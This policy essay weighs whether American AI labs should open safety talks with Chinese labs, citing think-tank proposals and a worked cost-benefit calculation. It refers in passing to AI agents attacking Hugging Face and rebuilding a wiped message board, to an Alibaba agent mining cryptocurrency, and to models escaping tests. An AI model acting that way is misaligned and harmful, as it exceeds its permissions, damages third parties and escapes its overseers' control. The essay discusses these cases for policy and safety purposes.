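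Around 1 September the state broadcaster CCTV set out two principles in a post that many people took as a sign of China's terms for the September talks. The two countries should distinguish a "genuine security threat" from mere technological competition, and the United States should first show that its rules bind its own companies, including through outside audits. The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has already met much of the second demand. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. Amodei writes that Anthropic has also begun working with the outside evaluators it promised in September.

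The labs still combine their safety message with support for chip controls. In his November essay, Amodei again called for coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". As long as he does both, Anthropic may be the wrong lab to send the first invitation.

An invitation may not need much moral credibility, though. The Center for American Progress suggests that China's leaders probably fear an uncontrollable American model more than a Chinese one, because they think they have their own labs under control. If so, believing that 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked another company would be enough for Beijing, even if it doubted that Altman is sincerely worried. OpenAI has published the evidence of the attack. Beijing would probably be more willing to listen to an engineer who could explain it than to a chief executive who had written an essay.

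### Why early contact might help

People take a long time to learn to talk frankly with a rival. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes a dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua that met quietly in neutral countries for five years, through a pandemic and two American presidencies. If OpenAI and DeepSeek took even a third as long to reach useful conversations, a first meeting in early 2027 would lead to them only in late 2028, which might already be too late on Amodei's timetable.

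Three analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before anything goes badly wrong. The July incidents show why. Hugging Face called the police because it didn't know who was attacking it. If the victim had been a Chinese power company and investigators had traced the attack to American servers, officials in Beijing might well have assumed that the US government was behind it. A phone call from OpenAI could have cleared this up, but only if someone in China knew the caller and had reason to believe them.

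Opportunities for talks can also close. After Biden and Xi agreed to hold AI talks in November 2023, Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* warned that the window "may be fleeting" and that the talks might turn into a "ritual airing of grievances". The governments then met only once before the talks lapsed.

But regular talks don't guarantee that either side will respond in a crisis. American and Chinese officers had held talks for decades, yet China's defence ministry declined the Pentagon's request for a call after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* warns that a line for AI incidents could go unused in the same way. Engineers might be more likely to respond, because they can answer a question about a malfunction without speaking for their country, but this is a guess, since nobody has tried it in a crisis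 between these labs.

### The case for waiting, or for leaving it to governments

Domino Theory reports that Bessent thinks serious talks are possible because of America's lead. Someone who agrees might prefer to wait until the lead is bigger, when Washington could ask for more.

Waiting for a larger lead makes some sense for a negotiation over limits, where each side gives something up. It makes much less sense for a workshop on testing, because nobody needs leverage to explain how a monitoring system failed. The lead also might not grow. Even a growing lead could backfire if Chinese officials concluded that talks were a way to lock it in.

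The risk of leaks is a better reason for caution. An American who explains how her lab caught a misbehaving agent may also reveal how the lab trains its agents. The Center for American Progress argues that better ways to control AI give no one a lasting advantage, and that American labs might gain from publishing them even if China published nothing. That goes a bit too far, because some safety methods also make models more useful. The Carnegie Endowment recommends a more cautious approach that it calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would improve its own safety work, and the two would share limited information about new threats and how to detect them.

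Talks could also lend respectability to people who don't deserve it. China exports more surveillance equipment than any other country, and Beijing could use photographs of Chinese labs meeting with OpenAI to present itself as a responsible AI power. The American labs would benefit too, by appearing responsible while they race to develop AI. Meeting quietly would remove most of the publicity value but make the talks harder for outsiders to scrutinise.

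Others object that private companies should not conduct foreign policy. Nobody elected Altman or Amodei, and both have commercial interests in US policy toward China. The Logan Act of 1799 forbids unauthorized Americans from negotiating with foreign governments over disputes with the United States, although no court has convicted anyone under it. An agreement between labs to slow down could also break competition law, and Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

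The objection applies to labs that bargain over the pace of AI, but not to engineers who exchange information. Before the September talks, Reuters reported that the US government itself had floated the idea of asking American and Chinese labs to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-driven cyberattacks. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who signed the July letter, wants labs to start designing ways to coordinate even before the government gets involved. A sensible lab would tell the State and Commerce Departments before it met anyone, which would address much of the worry about freelance diplomacy.

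Some former officials favour talks because they serve American interests. Jeannette Chu, who oversaw export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, called dialogue a matter of "self-preservation" at an Asia Society event in July. She said that Americans learn from talks where Chinese AI is going and what has failed there, and that without dialogue they would struggle to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

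Chu's former job makes her hard to dismiss as naive. But a Chinese official who wants to learn about American vulnerabilities could make the same argument, and any Chinese engineer who read her last remark might decide to say less. Her argument is a good reason to hold talks about accidents, where each side gains from the other's knowledge, but it is worrying when applied to talks about hacking.

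### When asking pays

A simple calculation shows how much depends on leaks. The numbers are invented. Suppose that asking a Chinese lab to talk costs 1 unit, mostly staff time and some political risk, and that a useful channel would be worth 20. If p is the chance of ending up with a useful channel, asking pays when:

p × 20 > 1, so p > 5%

Even a confirmed pessimist might accept those odds. Now suppose that leaks raise the cost to 10:

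p × 20 > 10, so p > 50%

Few people would put the chance that high. Much of the disagreement about whether to approach Chinese labs may therefore be about the harm from leaks rather than how willing the labs are to talk. An organiser who reduced that harm to 2, for example by sticking to published material, would lower the threshold to 10%, as long as the meeting was still useful.

The 50% figure is too pessimistic in one respect, because an invitation leaks nothing. The lab pays for leaks only if the other side accepts and the meeting takes place. Suppose the invitation costs 1 and the meeting costs another 9. If there is a 20% chance that the Chinese lab accepts, and a 70% chance that a meeting then leads to a useful channel, the expected gain is:

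0.20 × (0.70 × 20 − 9) − 1 = 0

So the overall chance of success only has to exceed 14% for asking to be worthwhile. Doubt that the lab would accept is a much weaker reason not to ask than doubt that a meeting would be useful.

The same method can compare asking now with waiting. If asking has a downside of 1 unit and a 30% chance of producing a channel worth 20 units, it is worth 5 units on average. Suppose that in a year a bigger American lead would raise the chance to 40%, but the channel would be worth only 12 units because AI had become more dangerous and there was less time to use the channel. With the same downside, waiting would be worth 3.8 units. The chance of success would have to rise to 50% for waiting to be as good as asking now.

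A lab could ask now and, if the answer is no, ask again in a year. The main argument against this is that a clumsy first attempt might spoil the second.

### First steps

A good first meeting would probably start with the Hugging Face attack. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown's CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, thinks Americans can influence China by being honest about what they are seeing and what they are doing about it. The Center for American Progress took up the idea and recommended that the US side open the September talks with a technical briefing on the attack and then take questions. China's account of those talks was a single sentence, so outsiders can't tell whether the briefing happened.

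The briefing would also suit a meeting between labs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) already covers how the message board appeared, how the agents rebuilt it after it was wiped, and why hard tasks "without a safe exit" may have contributed. An engineer could present this material without revealing anything new and save her listeners months of work. Alibaba could in turn describe its own case, in which an agent mined cryptocurrency on the company's computers.

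The Center for American Progress also proposed five results for the governments to aim at. By early December the public record on them looked like this:

| Proposal | Progress |
|---|---|
| A "red phone" for urgent AI safety concerns | Both governments agreed in September to set up an incident channel |
| A shared definition of a "genuine security threat" | None published |
| A regular working group on pacing that could include scientists and companies | None announced, though the governments promised another round of talks |
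| A joint declaration that research on controlling AI should be public | None announced |
| A joint statement by Trump and Xi on loss of control | None published; each government issued its own list of what they had agreed |

The definition would be a good next step, because CCTV asked for it too. It could start with a single case that is clearly not about commercial competition, such as a model that breaks out of a test and attacks a hospital. Xiao would rather start with misuse by terrorists and criminals, which also worries Bessent. Governments may find misuse an easier place to start, but the labs know more about models that escape.

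The organisers should also agree on who will attend. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the 2024 Geneva meeting a mismatch between experts and diplomats. Exchanging names and job titles a month beforehand would prevent another mismatch.

OpenAI seems open to some cooperation with China. Its head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, said in September that she was "cautiously optimistic" about the US and China working together and called communication a "starting place" (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China*).

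The easiest step requires no meeting. When Anthropic published its July findings, it encouraged other AI labs to search their own test records for similar incidents. Chinese labs could do this without visas, export licences or permission to travel. An American lab could, after checking with its lawyers, send its search method to DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and name an engineer and a date for comparing results. No American lab is publicly known to have made such a specific offer.
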